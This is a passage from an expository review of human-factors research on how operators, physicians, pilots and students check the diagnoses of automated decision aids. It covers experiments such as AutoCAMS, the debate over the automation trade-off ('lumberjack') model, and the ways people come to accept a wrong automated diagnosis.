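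Researchers who tested diagnostic aids on operators mostly measured how well the operators did. In the spring of 1991, a team at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested an aid called DISKET with nuclear operators on a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that the operators made better diagnoses with the aid and that it influenced how they solved the problem. That influence could mean that operators tested each of the aid's suggestions, or that they stopped looking at the symptoms.

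Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, compared operators who had an aid with a control group in a simulated nuclear plant. They had expected that the aid might help, but also that it might hurt by reducing operators to following advice or by giving them another system to understand and check. The aided group did better on faults with several causes and on faults they had not practised. But operators who simply copied a good aid's answers would also have done better, so the result doesn't show that anyone checked them. *Computerized operator support system and human performance* (2017) describes a more recent aid for detecting faults early, which was assessed with two licensed reactor crews. Two crews can give designers useful comments but are too few to establish how operators in general reason.

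*Fault management in supervisory control* reports an experiment in which 30 maritime students used one of two tools that gave the same advice on how to act. One tool displayed the correct action directly. The other required students to enter the values of the symptoms, so they had to look at the plant before they got an answer. Students who received the answer directly took more incorrect actions. When the researchers later took the tools away, the two groups performed equally well, but those who had entered symptoms worked in a more structured way.

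The advice in this experiment was correct, so the extra mistakes can't have come from following a wrong diagnosis. Handling the symptoms seems to have helped the students act properly on good advice, perhaps because they understood what it was for. The experiment didn't test whether handling the symptoms would also have helped them catch bad advice.

### Physicians judging correct and incorrect advice

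The most detailed record of people reasoning about a diagnosis they have been given comes from medicine. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians to think aloud while deciding whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). In the main experiment, 47 novices each judged three cases. They had only a lung scan for the first. For the other two, they also had a table of lung measurements that software had estimated from the scan, and a line of advice that read "COPD" or "NO COPD". The researchers wrote the advice themselves, making it correct in one case and incorrect in the other, but told the physicians that the system was 90 per cent accurate. The scan and the table always pointed to the right answer.

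With the scan alone, 77 per cent of the novice physicians were right, compared with 90 per cent when they had correct advice and 55 per cent when they had incorrect advice. The drop from 77 to 55 per cent is more striking because the physicians given incorrect advice had more good evidence than they had with the scan alone.

The recordings also show that 36 of the 44 novices who noticed the incorrect advice first reached the correct diagnosis, even though the wrong answer was on the screen the whole time. They can't have taken it from the advice, so they must have reasoned forward from the evidence. Yet only 24 of the 44 ended with the correct diagnosis, so at least 12 of the 20 final errors came from physicians who had been right and changed their minds. These physicians went wrong after reasoning forward, when they compared their answer with the system's and had to decide which to believe.

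Jussupow and colleagues sorted what the physicians did into five patterns, three of which have two versions.

| Pattern | What the physicians did | What the result depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation, from the data | Reached a diagnosis from the evidence and found that the advice agreed | Usually right |
| Confirmation, from the advice | Built their diagnosis on the advice, with little study of the evidence | Whether the advice was right |
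| Belief conformity, ignoring the advice | Kept their own diagnosis without looking again | Whether they were right at first |
| Belief conformity, favouring the advice | Gave up their own diagnosis without looking again | Whether the advice was right |
| Self-justification | Went back over the evidence behind their own diagnosis | Whether they were right at first |
| System-justification, supporting the advice | Looked for evidence that would make the advice right | Whether the advice was right |
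| System-justification, explaining away | Looked for a reason why the system had gone wrong | Whether they were right at first |
| Active consideration | Examined both diagnoses against the evidence | Usually right |

One novice who favoured the advice had looked at four pieces of evidence and diagnosed COPD. When she noticed that the system's diagnosis differed from hers, she didn't return to the scan. She wondered aloud how accurate she and the system were, said that in a real clinic she would ask an expert, and settled on "NO COPD". She was weighing her own reliability against the system's. An operator would be doing the same by reasoning that the aid has been right all year and that they have only been in the job since March.

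A participant who used active consideration had also decided on COPD before she took in the system's contrary advice. She said she had deliberately made her diagnosis without looking at the advice. She then went through the scan again from top to bottom, considered what might support the system's answer, and kept her own. Active consideration comes closest of all the patterns to combining forward and backward reasoning.

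The 12 experienced radiologists, who averaged about nine years of practice, relied less than the novices on the advice when forming their first impression, and they considered more alternative diagnoses. But they also ignored disagreeing advice more often, including when it was correct, and more often looked for a diagnosis that would fit both the advice and their own view. Their accuracy with advice did not differ significantly from that of the novices, but a sample of 12 could easily miss a real difference, so experience may still improve accuracy. The results suggest that experienced people may make different mistakes from novices.

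Some of this may not carry over to a control room. The physicians had a still picture and two possible answers, while an operator has changing readings and perhaps dozens of possible faults. The physicians had all their information on one screen and weren't allowed to ask for more tests or a second opinion, although half of those who favoured the advice said they would have liked to consult an expert. An operator has to search for readings but can also send someone to check the tank. The physicians also saw the system give wrong advice in half the cases, in a single session of less than half an hour. Operators may work with the same aid for years and see it fail only a few times, which would lead them to trust or distrust it much more strongly.

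An operator who has diagnosed a leak but sees "inlet valve blocked" on the screen seems likely to face the same conflict, and the same choice between going back to the evidence and deciding which diagnosis to trust.

### Seeing the answer first

Backward reasoning risks letting the proposed diagnosis bias how the operator interprets the evidence. One of the novice physicians read out the system's incorrect diagnosis of COPD before looking at the scan. The participant thought the base of the lungs looked fairly normal, with much less damaged tissue than in the previous patient, but still concluded that the patient had a milder form of COPD.

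Jussupow and colleagues tested the effect of order by giving another 21 novices the scan and the table first and showing the advice only after they had made their own assessment. The delay changed how these physicians reasoned. Fewer based their diagnosis on the advice and more ignored it, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from the main group's, whether the advice was correct or incorrect. The group was small, and any gain from relying less on wrong advice may have come with a loss from ignoring good advice.

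### Looking for evidence that agrees

Recker and colleagues believed that their cadets followed a "positive-test strategy", looking mainly where their current hypothesis predicted something abnormal. They inferred this from the large number of tests, which is fairly weak evidence. They also defended the strategy. Most gauges in Turbinia read normal, so an abnormal reading where the hypothesis predicted one was unlikely to be a coincidence. A positive test can also count against the hypothesis. An operator who suspects a blocked valve and finds the valve command at its usual 50 per cent has good reason to drop the idea. The strategy is weakest when rival faults would produce the same abnormal reading.

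Reinterpreting the evidence to fit a diagnosis is more serious, and the physicians' recordings contain clear cases. One participant listed several signs of COPD and then noticed that the advice was "NO COPD". He decided that the patient had emphysema, a kind of lung damage that often comes with COPD, but not necessarily COPD itself. This let him accept both the scan and the advice, but it was wrong. A tank operator would do the same by deciding that the inlet meter had drifted in order to keep the diagnosis "inlet valve blocked".

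People who distrust the advice can do the same thing in reverse. Another participant rejected incorrect advice because she thought one lung-density value had caused the system's error. That value was consistent with the others, and the advice was wrong only because the researchers had made it so. She got the right answer, but the same reasoning would have let her dismiss correct advice. Physicians who explained the advice away were about as confident as those who had weighed both sides, with average ratings of 3.34 and 3.30 on the same scale. An operator's confidence after a check is therefore a poor guide to how good the check was.

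### Remembering and forgetting symptoms

A diagnosis can also distort memory. Arkes and Harkness showed in 1980 that people who had made a diagnosis later tended to "recognise" symptoms that fitted it but that they had never seen. An operator who decides at two o'clock that a valve is blocked might by three remember a low inflow that was never on the screen. Accepting an aid's diagnosis plausibly has the same effect, but that is an extrapolation, because the people in the experiments made the diagnosis themselves and weren't working in control rooms. Operators can guard against false memories by checking the recorded trend when they need a past reading.

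Forgetting is better documented in technical work. Kim, Yoon and Choi (1997) note in *A Symptom-Bookkeeping Aiding for Fault Diagnosis in Dynamic Systems* that operators can hide symptoms by their own actions. For example, closing the valves on either side of a leaking pipe stops the leak and removes the evidence for it. The operator then has to remember the earlier readings and what the plant had been doing. Undoing the actions in reverse order seldom restores the original state.

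In one experiment, twelve students diagnosed faults in a simulated feedwater system from a nuclear plant. Those who had no running record of their actions and observations repeated more tests than those who had one, and took almost twice as long to find new faults. They also "drifted" after a symptom disappeared from the screen. When working from symptoms, they sometimes dropped the hidden one for a less useful one that was still visible. When working from hypotheses, they sometimes lost track of their list of candidates and replaced it with a worse one based on the newest symptoms. Memory failures thus harmed reasoning from both symptoms and hypotheses, at least in students diagnosing without an automated answer.

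Kim and colleagues also cite Raaijmakers and Verduyn (1996), who observed in *Individual differences and the effects of an information aid* that people tended to forget what they had checked and why they had rejected a hypothesis. This could be particularly harmful when an operator uses an aid. Suppose an operator ruled out a blocked valve at half past one because the flows differed, and has since stopped the pump and shut the inlet. The aid now displays "inlet valve blocked". Both flows are now zero, so an operator who has forgotten the earlier difference has no obvious reason to object. No experiment described here tested that situation, but each step in it has some support.

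Several disturbances at once strain attention further. In another experiment in *Fault management in supervisory control*, 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances, some of which were false alarms. The students tended to deal with these one at a time, which the paper calls tunnel vision. This was one reason they coped poorly when one fault caused others. An operator who works this way may check an aid's diagnosis only against the symptoms of the disturbance at hand and miss contrary evidence elsewhere in the plant.

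### Knowing how the plant works

Operators need knowledge of the plant both to reason from symptoms to a fault and to check a proposed fault against the symptoms. An operator who doesn't know that a leak makes inlet flow exceed outlet flow won't think of a leak when they see that difference, and won't know to look for the difference when an aid proposes a leak.

Raaijmakers and Verduyn studied this with engineers from the control centres of Dutch navy frigates, who are closer to working plant operators than students are. The engineers had to solve unfamiliar faults without an automated diagnosis, and the number they solved correlated very strongly (0.85) with how much they knew about the system. In a second experiment, the researchers supplied missing system knowledge through a simple help facility, and the share of correct solutions rose from 62 to 89 per cent. This suggests that knowledge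 itself improves diagnosis, and that the correlation doesn't arise only because abler engineers both learn more and diagnose better. Raaijmakers and Verduyn used this result to challenge Morris and Rouse's earlier conclusion that teaching people the principles behind a system improves their fault-finding less than teaching them diagnostic procedures.

Wrong knowledge may do more harm than missing knowledge, because it gives the operator no reason to hesitate. Abbott's *Fault Diagnosis*, part of NASA research on how pilots diagnose faults, reports an experiment in which a person's diagnoses could be predicted from their mental model, meaning their understanding of how the system works. If the model is wrong, the errors should be predictable too. An operator who believes that the tank's inlet meter is downstream of the leaking pipe, when it is really upstream, will reason correctly from the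 flows and still conclude that the pipe is intact. If the aid then names the pipe, the operator will reject a correct diagnosis even after checking it carefully.

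## How much operators check, and how often a wrong diagnosis gets through

To measure how thoroughly people check a diagnosis, researchers need to know which readings would confirm it or rule it out, and which ones each person looked at. This is difficult in a real control room, because many displays are visible at once and nobody has listed those readings for every fault. Much of the evidence comes instead from AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system.

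### A plant with hidden readings

AutoCAMS regulates oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and normally keeps all five within range automatically. In version 2.0, nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, such as a blocked valve, a leaking valve or a failed sensor. When a fault occurs, a red master alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to identify the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute, and the operator controls the affected supply by hand in the meantime. If the repair was right, the alarm turns green and automatic control resumes. Otherwise the alarm stays red, and the operator has to keep controlling the supply by hand until they find the right repair.

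The screen hides the tank levels, flows and history graphs until the operator clicks on one, which then stays visible for ten seconds. As side tasks, operators record the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click an icon as fast as they can whenever it appears, about twice a minute. Checking a diagnosis therefore takes time away from other work, as it would in a control room.

The diagnostic aid, AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent), displays a diagnosis when the alarm comes on. Operators can check the diagnosis by opening the same readings they would use to find the fault themselves.

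### Counting the checks

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, worked out in advance which parameters an operator had to check for each fault. The simplest faults needed two readings, and moderately difficult ones needed three or four. The hardest needed two readings and two control actions, because two faults looked alike until the operator acted on the plant. The tank has a similar problem when the leak could be in either the tank or the inlet pipe.

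The computer logged every click between the alarm and the first repair order, and Manzey and colleagues calculated the share of necessary steps each participant had taken. In the tank example, an operator checking the diagnosis "inlet valve blocked" who opened the valve command, the inlet flow and the level would score two out of three because they missed the outlet flow. The researchers also kept a longer list of "relevant" readings, which were useful but not essential, and timed how long participants took before ordering a repair.

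The score is easy to misread in two ways. First, a high average can hide incomplete checks. If every fault has four necessary readings, an operator who checks three faults completely but misses one reading on the fourth averages almost 94 per cent, even though a quarter of the diagnoses were incompletely checked. Second, a click shows only that a reading was on the screen. The participant may not have compared it with anything, which turned out to matter a lot.

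### Eighteen correct diagnoses and one wrong one

Manzey and colleagues recruited 56 engineering students who had never used AutoCAMS. The students learned the system and its faults in a four-and-a-half-hour session, and all passed a test at the end. On a second day, the researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. A second had an aid that displayed only a diagnosis, and a third had one that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid carried out those actions once the participant approved them.

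The participants with an aid practised with it first, and it was always right during practice. The researchers told them it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes, with six faults in each. Everyone worked without an aid in the first and last blocks. The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 faults in the three middle blocks, but misdiagnosed a further fault at the end of the fourth block.

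| | No aid | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Diagnosis, with actions carried out on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnoses in block 1, before anyone had an aid | 87% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
| Correct first diagnoses in blocks 2 to 4 | 91% | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Average time to identify a fault in blocks 2 to 4 | Longer | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
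| Wrong answers on the fault that the aid misdiagnosed | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

When the aids were right, participants using them made almost no mistakes and found faults faster. The most automated aid also kept oxygen closer to its target, as one would expect, since it also did the stabilising. Oxygen was out of range for an average of 103 seconds with that aid, compared with 143 seconds for participants who received only a diagnosis. Participants who used the most automated aid rated their workload lowest, and they immediately got better at recording carbon dioxide on time.

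Users of the most automated aid identified the fault seven or eight seconds faster than users of the other two, even though all three aids displayed the same diagnosis at the same moment. They were faster because they accepted the diagnosis sooner.

Using an aid for two hours did not measurably harm the participants' ability to diagnose faults on their own. They identified faults faster in the last block than in the first, probably through practice. Participants whose aid left the control actions to them also got better at stabilising the oxygen manually, while those with the most automated aid got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues describe this effect as weak, although two hours is a short time in which to lose a skill.

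### How much the participants checked

On average, participants took 93.5 per cent of the necessary steps before accepting a diagnosis. This share did not change significantly over the three aided blocks, and its overall average did not differ significantly between the three aids. Over time, participants opened fewer of the readings that were relevant but not necessary. They seem to have sensibly saved effort by learning which readings settled a diagnosis and no longer opening the others.

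Participants checked diagnoses less thoroughly when checking was harder. They took 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1 per cent for intermediate ones and 91.1 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest faults, participants with the most automated aid took significantly fewer steps than the others. Most of them opened the necessary readings but tended to leave out the control actions. These participants never had to control the system after approving a repair, and Manzey and colleagues suggest they may have carried that habit over into checking.

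Skipping the control actions was a more serious lapse than it looks from the percentages, because two faults produced the same readings and the actions were needed to tell them apart. A participant who opened both readings but skipped the actions could not have noticed if the aid had confused the two faults.

### How many accepted the wrong diagnosis

Of the 42 participants using an aid, 18 accepted its diagnosis when it was wrong. The fault was not especially difficult, since 13 of the 14 participants without an aid identified it correctly. Seeing the wrong diagnosis made people much more likely to get the fault wrong.

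The 43 per cent result comes from only 42 people, so it is compatible with a true rate of about 29 to 58 per cent. The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant, but groups of 14 are too small to reveal any but large differences. In two earlier AutoCAMS studies that Manzey and colleagues review, 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Participants with an aid were still more accurate over the 19 faults in the middle blocks, diagnosing about 98 per cent correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for participants without one. Even someone who accepted every diagnosis from the aid unchecked would have been right 18 times out of 19. Whether a plant should accept that error rate depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis could do.

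### Opening a reading without taking it in

Incomplete checking explains only some of the cases in which people accept a wrong diagnosis. In the earlier AutoCAMS studies, most of the people who accepted one had checked it incompletely. But in the 2012 experiment, only 7 of the 18 who did so had left out a necessary step. The other 11 had opened all the information they needed to see that the aid was wrong, and then ordered the repair it recommended.

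While the aid was right, participants who would later accept its wrong diagnosis spent as long on each reading as those who would reject it. When the aid was wrong, those who rejected its diagnosis spent much longer on each reading, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace, as if the readings were what they expected.

Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. They compare it with a simulator experiment in which pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's mode but still made errors about the mode. On this account, the participants kept opening the right readings, as trained, but no longer paid attention to what the readings showed.

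The participants might instead have noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway, or they might have misunderstood the readings. Manzey and colleagues consider the first explanation unlikely because someone who notices a contradiction would normally take longer over it. They reject the second because the participants were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis. The group without an aid had the same training, read the same instruments and succeeded, which also counts against misunderstanding.

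The timing evidence is indirect, however. The published comparison covers all 18 participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis, including the seven who skipped a step, so it doesn't show how the other 11 behaved as a separate group. Participants may also have slowed down because they had noticed a contradiction, in which case telling operators to take more time over each reading might achieve little. A follow-up experiment, which questioned participants right after they accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, supports the attention explanation, but only five of them had checked everything and still accepted the diagnosis.

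Many AutoCAMS participants may never have realised that there was a conflict to resolve. The novice physicians who judged lung scans seem to have gone wrong later, when many of them gave up a correct diagnosis of their own. One possible reason for the difference is that the physicians had to talk through each case aloud, which made it hard to look at the evidence without thinking about it. The AutoCAMS participants worked in silence and had just confirmed 18 correct diagnoses in a row.

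A plant's records of which displays its operators opened may not show whether they checked the diagnosis. Suppose the tank's control system keeps the bypass closed until the operator has opened the displays for the valve command and both flow readings. Its records would then show a complete check every time. But an operator could open all three displays, read an inlet flow of 12 and an outlet flow of 10, and approve "inlet valve blocked" without noticing that the two numbers differ.

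### An experiment in which more automation went with more checking

Ten years earlier, an experiment with an older version of AutoCAMS had produced a different result. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of support. The lowest level gave participants a computerised guide to finding faults. The middle level displayed a diagnosis and a recovery plan, and the highest also carried out the plan unless the participant objected. In 10 per cent of trials the support failed completely, and participants had to manage without it.

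Participants took longer to identify faults when the support failed. Those at the middle level of automation slowed down more than those at the highest level, where Lorenz and colleagues had expected the largest effect. Records of which readings participants opened suggest that those at the highest level may have slowed down less because they used the time the aid saved them on recovery work to assess the fault for themselves. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that a high degree of automation can help people understand a fault, as long as the display makes the readings easy to get at.

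Manzey and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how participants gave consent. In the 2002 experiment, the most automated aid waited a fixed time before starting the repair, so that participants could veto it. Accepting the diagnosis quickly did not start the repair any sooner, so participants could use the wait to check. In the 2012 experiment, the aid started the repair as soon as the participant approved it, so each reading they opened beforehand delayed the repair. Manzey and colleagues add that strong practice effects make the 2002 results harder to interpret.

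The waiting time is a plausible explanation, but neither experiment tested it by varying the wait alone. If it is correct, designers can influence checking without changing how much work the aid does. An aid that will open the tank's bypass in 60 seconds gives the operator a free minute to read the flow meters. But it will also open the bypass if the operator spends that minute on another alarm.

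The two experiments also tested different kinds of failure. In the 2002 experiment, the support disappeared, which is obvious to the person using it, and there was no wrong diagnosis to accept. Its results indicate how well participants kept track of the plant while they had help, but not how many would have caught a misdiagnosis.

### Checking after a night without sleep

Tired operators might rely more on an aid, because accepting a diagnosis is easier than testing it. Manzey's laboratory tested this with another 32 engineering students. Half used an aid that only displayed a diagnosis, and the others used one that also carried out the repair. Each student worked one session during the day and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the day session first. The aid was correct throughout the first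 session and misdiagnosed one fault near the end of the second, so 16 students encountered the error while rested and 16 while short of sleep.

| | By day | After more than 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Share of necessary parameters checked | 92% | 97% |
| Average time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The sleepy students checked more, and only one of them accepted the wrong diagnosis. But they reacted more slowly in one of the side tasks and rated the work as more demanding. Those who had been using the more automated aid also had particular trouble going back to manual work when they lost it at the end of the night session.

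The students may have known that they were likely to make mistakes and taken more care to compensate. They may also have opened more readings to stay awake. In either case, tired operators in a plant might not do the same. The students stayed up for a single night for an experiment and had little else to attend to, whereas an operator on a fifth consecutive night shift, with several alarms sounding, may have no effort to spare.

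In the daytime sessions, 44 per cent of the rested students accepted the wrong diagnosis, almost the same share as in the 2012 experiment. The seven who accepted it had taken an average of only 61.5 per cent of the necessary steps for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had taken all of them. Incomplete checking explains these errors fairly well, whereas most of the participants who erred in the 2012 experiment had opened every necessary reading. With seven people in one group and 18 in the other, the difference could be partly chance. Designers have reason to guard against both incomplete checking and errors that occur despite complete checking.

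### Would working operators do the same?

The error rate in the AutoCAMS experiments could be too high or too low for control room operators. The participants were students with about a day of training, and a wrong repair only meant some extra work for them. Operators might catch more errors, because they are responsible for real equipment and a colleague may notice what they miss. But the students dealt with a fault about every seven minutes, shortly after the researchers had warned them to check. Operators may go for months without a serious fault and see the same aid be right for years, so they might catch fewer errors. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years, and that an experiment has to compress them into a few hours.

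The diagnoses were also unusually easy to check. The students had studied all nine faults, and the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. In a plant, an unforeseen fault might produce readings consistent with the aid's wrong diagnosis on every available display, so even a careful check of all of them would not expose the error.

*Novices as models of expert operators*, a study from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's human performance test facility, concludes that student novices can stand in for expert operators to help identify safety concerns related to workload. This makes the AutoCAMS findings on workload more credible, but it doesn't show whether experts check diagnoses the way students do.

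Researchers have argued most about the trade-off model, in which more automation helps until it fails. Its supporters nicknamed this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 18 experiments. Across them, more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer knowledge of what the system was doing (situation awareness).

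Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and one of those four tested military personnel on tasks outside their expertise. Looking at the four separately, they found no case in which more automation went with worse performance after a failure or poorer situation awareness. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the meta-analysis ranked results by statistical significance, so an experiment too small to detect an effect received the same score of zero as one with no effect to detect. Some of the four also did not measure performance after a failure.

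### The dispute over the nuclear experiments

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear operators. Crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant, with varying degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, the opposite of what the trade-off model predicts. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

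Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, who support the trade-off model, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested it properly. They pointed out that the failure in the simulator was a plant valve that did not close, while the computer system supporting the crews kept working. An aid that works correctly could well help a crew manage a plant fault, so there was little reason to expect more automation to do harm.

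Their other objections concern the measurements. To test situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators which plant variables were important, not what values those variables had. A crew member can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance after a failure. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off model, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.

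Those ratings appear in slides that Jamieson and Skraaning presented in 2018, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Operators rated how well they and the automation worked together and how much difficulty they had carrying out the procedures. Both ratings varied significantly with the degree of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning mark the difficulty result as support for the lumberjack model. Operators can misjudge their own performance, but they may also notice difficulties that a coarse measure misses.

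In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept to their conclusion that the trade-off model lacks support in complex work. Their experiment is a good reason not to assume that results from students carry over to licensed crews. But no one gave these crews a wrong diagnosis, so the experiment can't show how often they would have accepted one. The objection about the valve is the most important one for that question.

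The 2018 slides describe other experiments that looked for the predicted effects. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the results for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and picked out 17 probable cases for experts to examine. They concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. In another experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on performance after a failure. One slide describes the participants in that experiment as mostly engineers who worked alone, while another lists them as licensed operators, so it is unclear how much the experiment adds to the evidence on professionals.

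Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether a real plant has a single degree of automation that researchers can measure. In a 1998 experiment, experts had classified six simulated nuclear scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification by counting how often, and for how long, the plant's controllers, protection systems and automatic programs were active. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. AutoCAMS avoids this problem because the researchers built its three aids to differ in known ways, but a plant manager who wants to apply the results has no such scale.

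### Pilots who received wrong advice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested more directly how professionals respond to a faulty diagnosis. In their experiment, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, commercial pilots in a simulator used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses. One version of the aid showed only where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do.

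Both versions helped the pilots when the aid was right. When it was wrong, pilots who had it did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though they could feel the aircraft moving in ways that contradicted it. So experienced professionals do accept wrong diagnoses. The harm was greater with the more automated version, which recommended a response. Jamieson and Skraaning include the experiment among their four studies of non-students, but their table lists only its result for routine performance.

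The pilots' results differ from those in AutoCAMS, where the degree of automation made no significant difference to how many people accepted the wrong diagnosis. The small groups may be one reason. Another may be that the AutoCAMS experimenters counted who accepted the diagnosis, which all three aids displayed in the same way. The pilots also had to respond to the problem, and one version of the aid left them to choose how. With that version, a pilot who had read "tail ice" still had to think about what to do, and so had another chance to notice that the aircraft was not behaving as it should.

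## How an aid's earlier errors change later checking

When Manzey and colleagues compared three diagnostic aids, students saw the aid make its first mistake after 18 correct diagnoses. An operator who has used the same aid for years has probably noticed at least one mistake already, and trainers can make sure new operators see one early. Manzey and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which some of the students saw the aid fail at the start.

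Manzey and colleagues expected operators' experience with an aid to affect later checking through two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis should raise the operator's trust a little, so that they check a little less. Because the aid is usually right, nothing goes wrong, and the shorter check starts to feel safe. A wrong diagnosis should lower trust and prompt fuller checks. They expected errors to have a much stronger effect than correct diagnoses, since earlier studies had found that a single failure can reduce trust considerably.

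### One wrong diagnosis at the start

The 88 engineering students in this experiment all used the most automated of the three aids, which carried out the repair on approval. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the training in more detail. The students spent about four hours learning to find and manage seven faults without an aid, and on a second day they had to pass a 45-minute practical test. Both publications cover the same 88 students, so they count as one piece of evidence.

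As in the first experiment, the students practised with an aid that was always right, and the researchers warned them that it could be wrong. Half of the students then saw it fail before the final error, which served as the test. The researchers also varied how many correct diagnoses the aid gave before that error.

| What the aid displayed | Length of session | Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis |
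|---|---|---|
| 5 correct diagnoses, then a wrong one | 30 minutes | 6 of 22 |
| A wrong diagnosis, 5 correct ones, then a wrong one | 30 minutes | 0 of 22 |
| 20 correct diagnoses, then a wrong one | 2 hours | 3 of 22 |
| A wrong diagnosis, 20 correct ones, then a wrong one | 2 hours | 2 of 22 |

The researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so nobody could guess that the session was about to end.

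Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The difference is only just statistically significant, and would have missed the usual threshold if one more student who had seen the aid fail had accepted the diagnosis. The results are compatible with true acceptance rates of about 11 to 35 per cent among students who have not seen the aid fail and 1 to 15 per cent among those who have.

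The number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one made no significant difference to whether students accepted it. Six students accepted it after five correct diagnoses, and five did after 20. The first feedback loop should have produced more errors after the longer run, but practice may have offset any growing carelessness, since students in the longer sessions had dealt with four times as many faults. Two hours may also be too short for carelessness to develop.

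Almost all the benefit of the early failure was in the short sessions, where students who had experienced it made no errors and the others made six. In the long sessions, the figures were two and three. These counts are so small that chance explains the smaller benefit in the long sessions just as well as the lesson wearing off within two hours, and the records of what the students checked suggest that it did not wear off.

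Even without an early failure, these students did better than those in the first experiment, where 43 per cent of those with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis. The later students had an extra day of preparation and had to show that they could find faults in practice, while the earlier students only had to pass a questionnaire. That may partly explain why the later students did better, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

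### Trust recovered, but checking did not fall

The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end of the session. To hide their interest in this question, the researchers mixed it with 17 others about the trustworthiness and reliability of different parts of the simulated plant. They tracked the ratings in the two groups that worked for two hours.

Students who began with correct diagnoses trusted the aid more and more over the first three blocks. After the wrong diagnosis at the end, their trust fell slightly below where it had started. Trust dropped sharply among students who began with a wrong diagnosis, and was still low half an hour later, after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The second wrong diagnosis lowered it again, but by less than the first.

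Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early error. The figure is approximate, because the last rating before the second error came after only 15. Participants also did not rate their trust immediately after the first error, so it may have fallen further than the ratings show.

The students who had seen an early error opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings on faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. The first group therefore skipped about one necessary reading in 38, and the second about one in 12. This gap did not change significantly over the two hours. The early-error group's checking remained almost complete as its trust recovered, and the other group's checking did not fall significantly as its trust rose.

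Asking operators how much they trust an aid could therefore mislead a plant manager, because their ratings can return to the old level even if their way of checking does not. The fuller checks did not clearly slow operators down, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to approve a diagnosis.

It is less clear why students kept checking after their trust recovered. An early error may have led them to adopt a routine of opening every necessary reading, which they kept to after they stopped worrying about the aid. If so, the routine is useful, but people might start opening the readings without taking them in.

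### Three routes to a commission error

The second experiment also tested whether students had taken in the readings. The simulation stopped as soon as a student approved or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. The student then had to state what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings compared with one another. The researchers checked these answers against the computer's log of what the student had opened.

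By combining the two sources, the researchers could sort the 11 students who had accepted the wrong diagnosis by the kind of mistake they had made. The table illustrates each kind with the example of a leaking tank that has an inlet flow of 12 and an outlet flow of 10, while the aid displays "inlet valve blocked".

| Route to the error | What the tank operator would do | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | Read the valve command and the level, approve the diagnosis and never look at the flows | 6 |
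| Check without attention | Open every reading, approve the diagnosis and be unable to report afterwards that the flows differed | 4 |
| Discounting the evidence | Notice that the flows differ and approve the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

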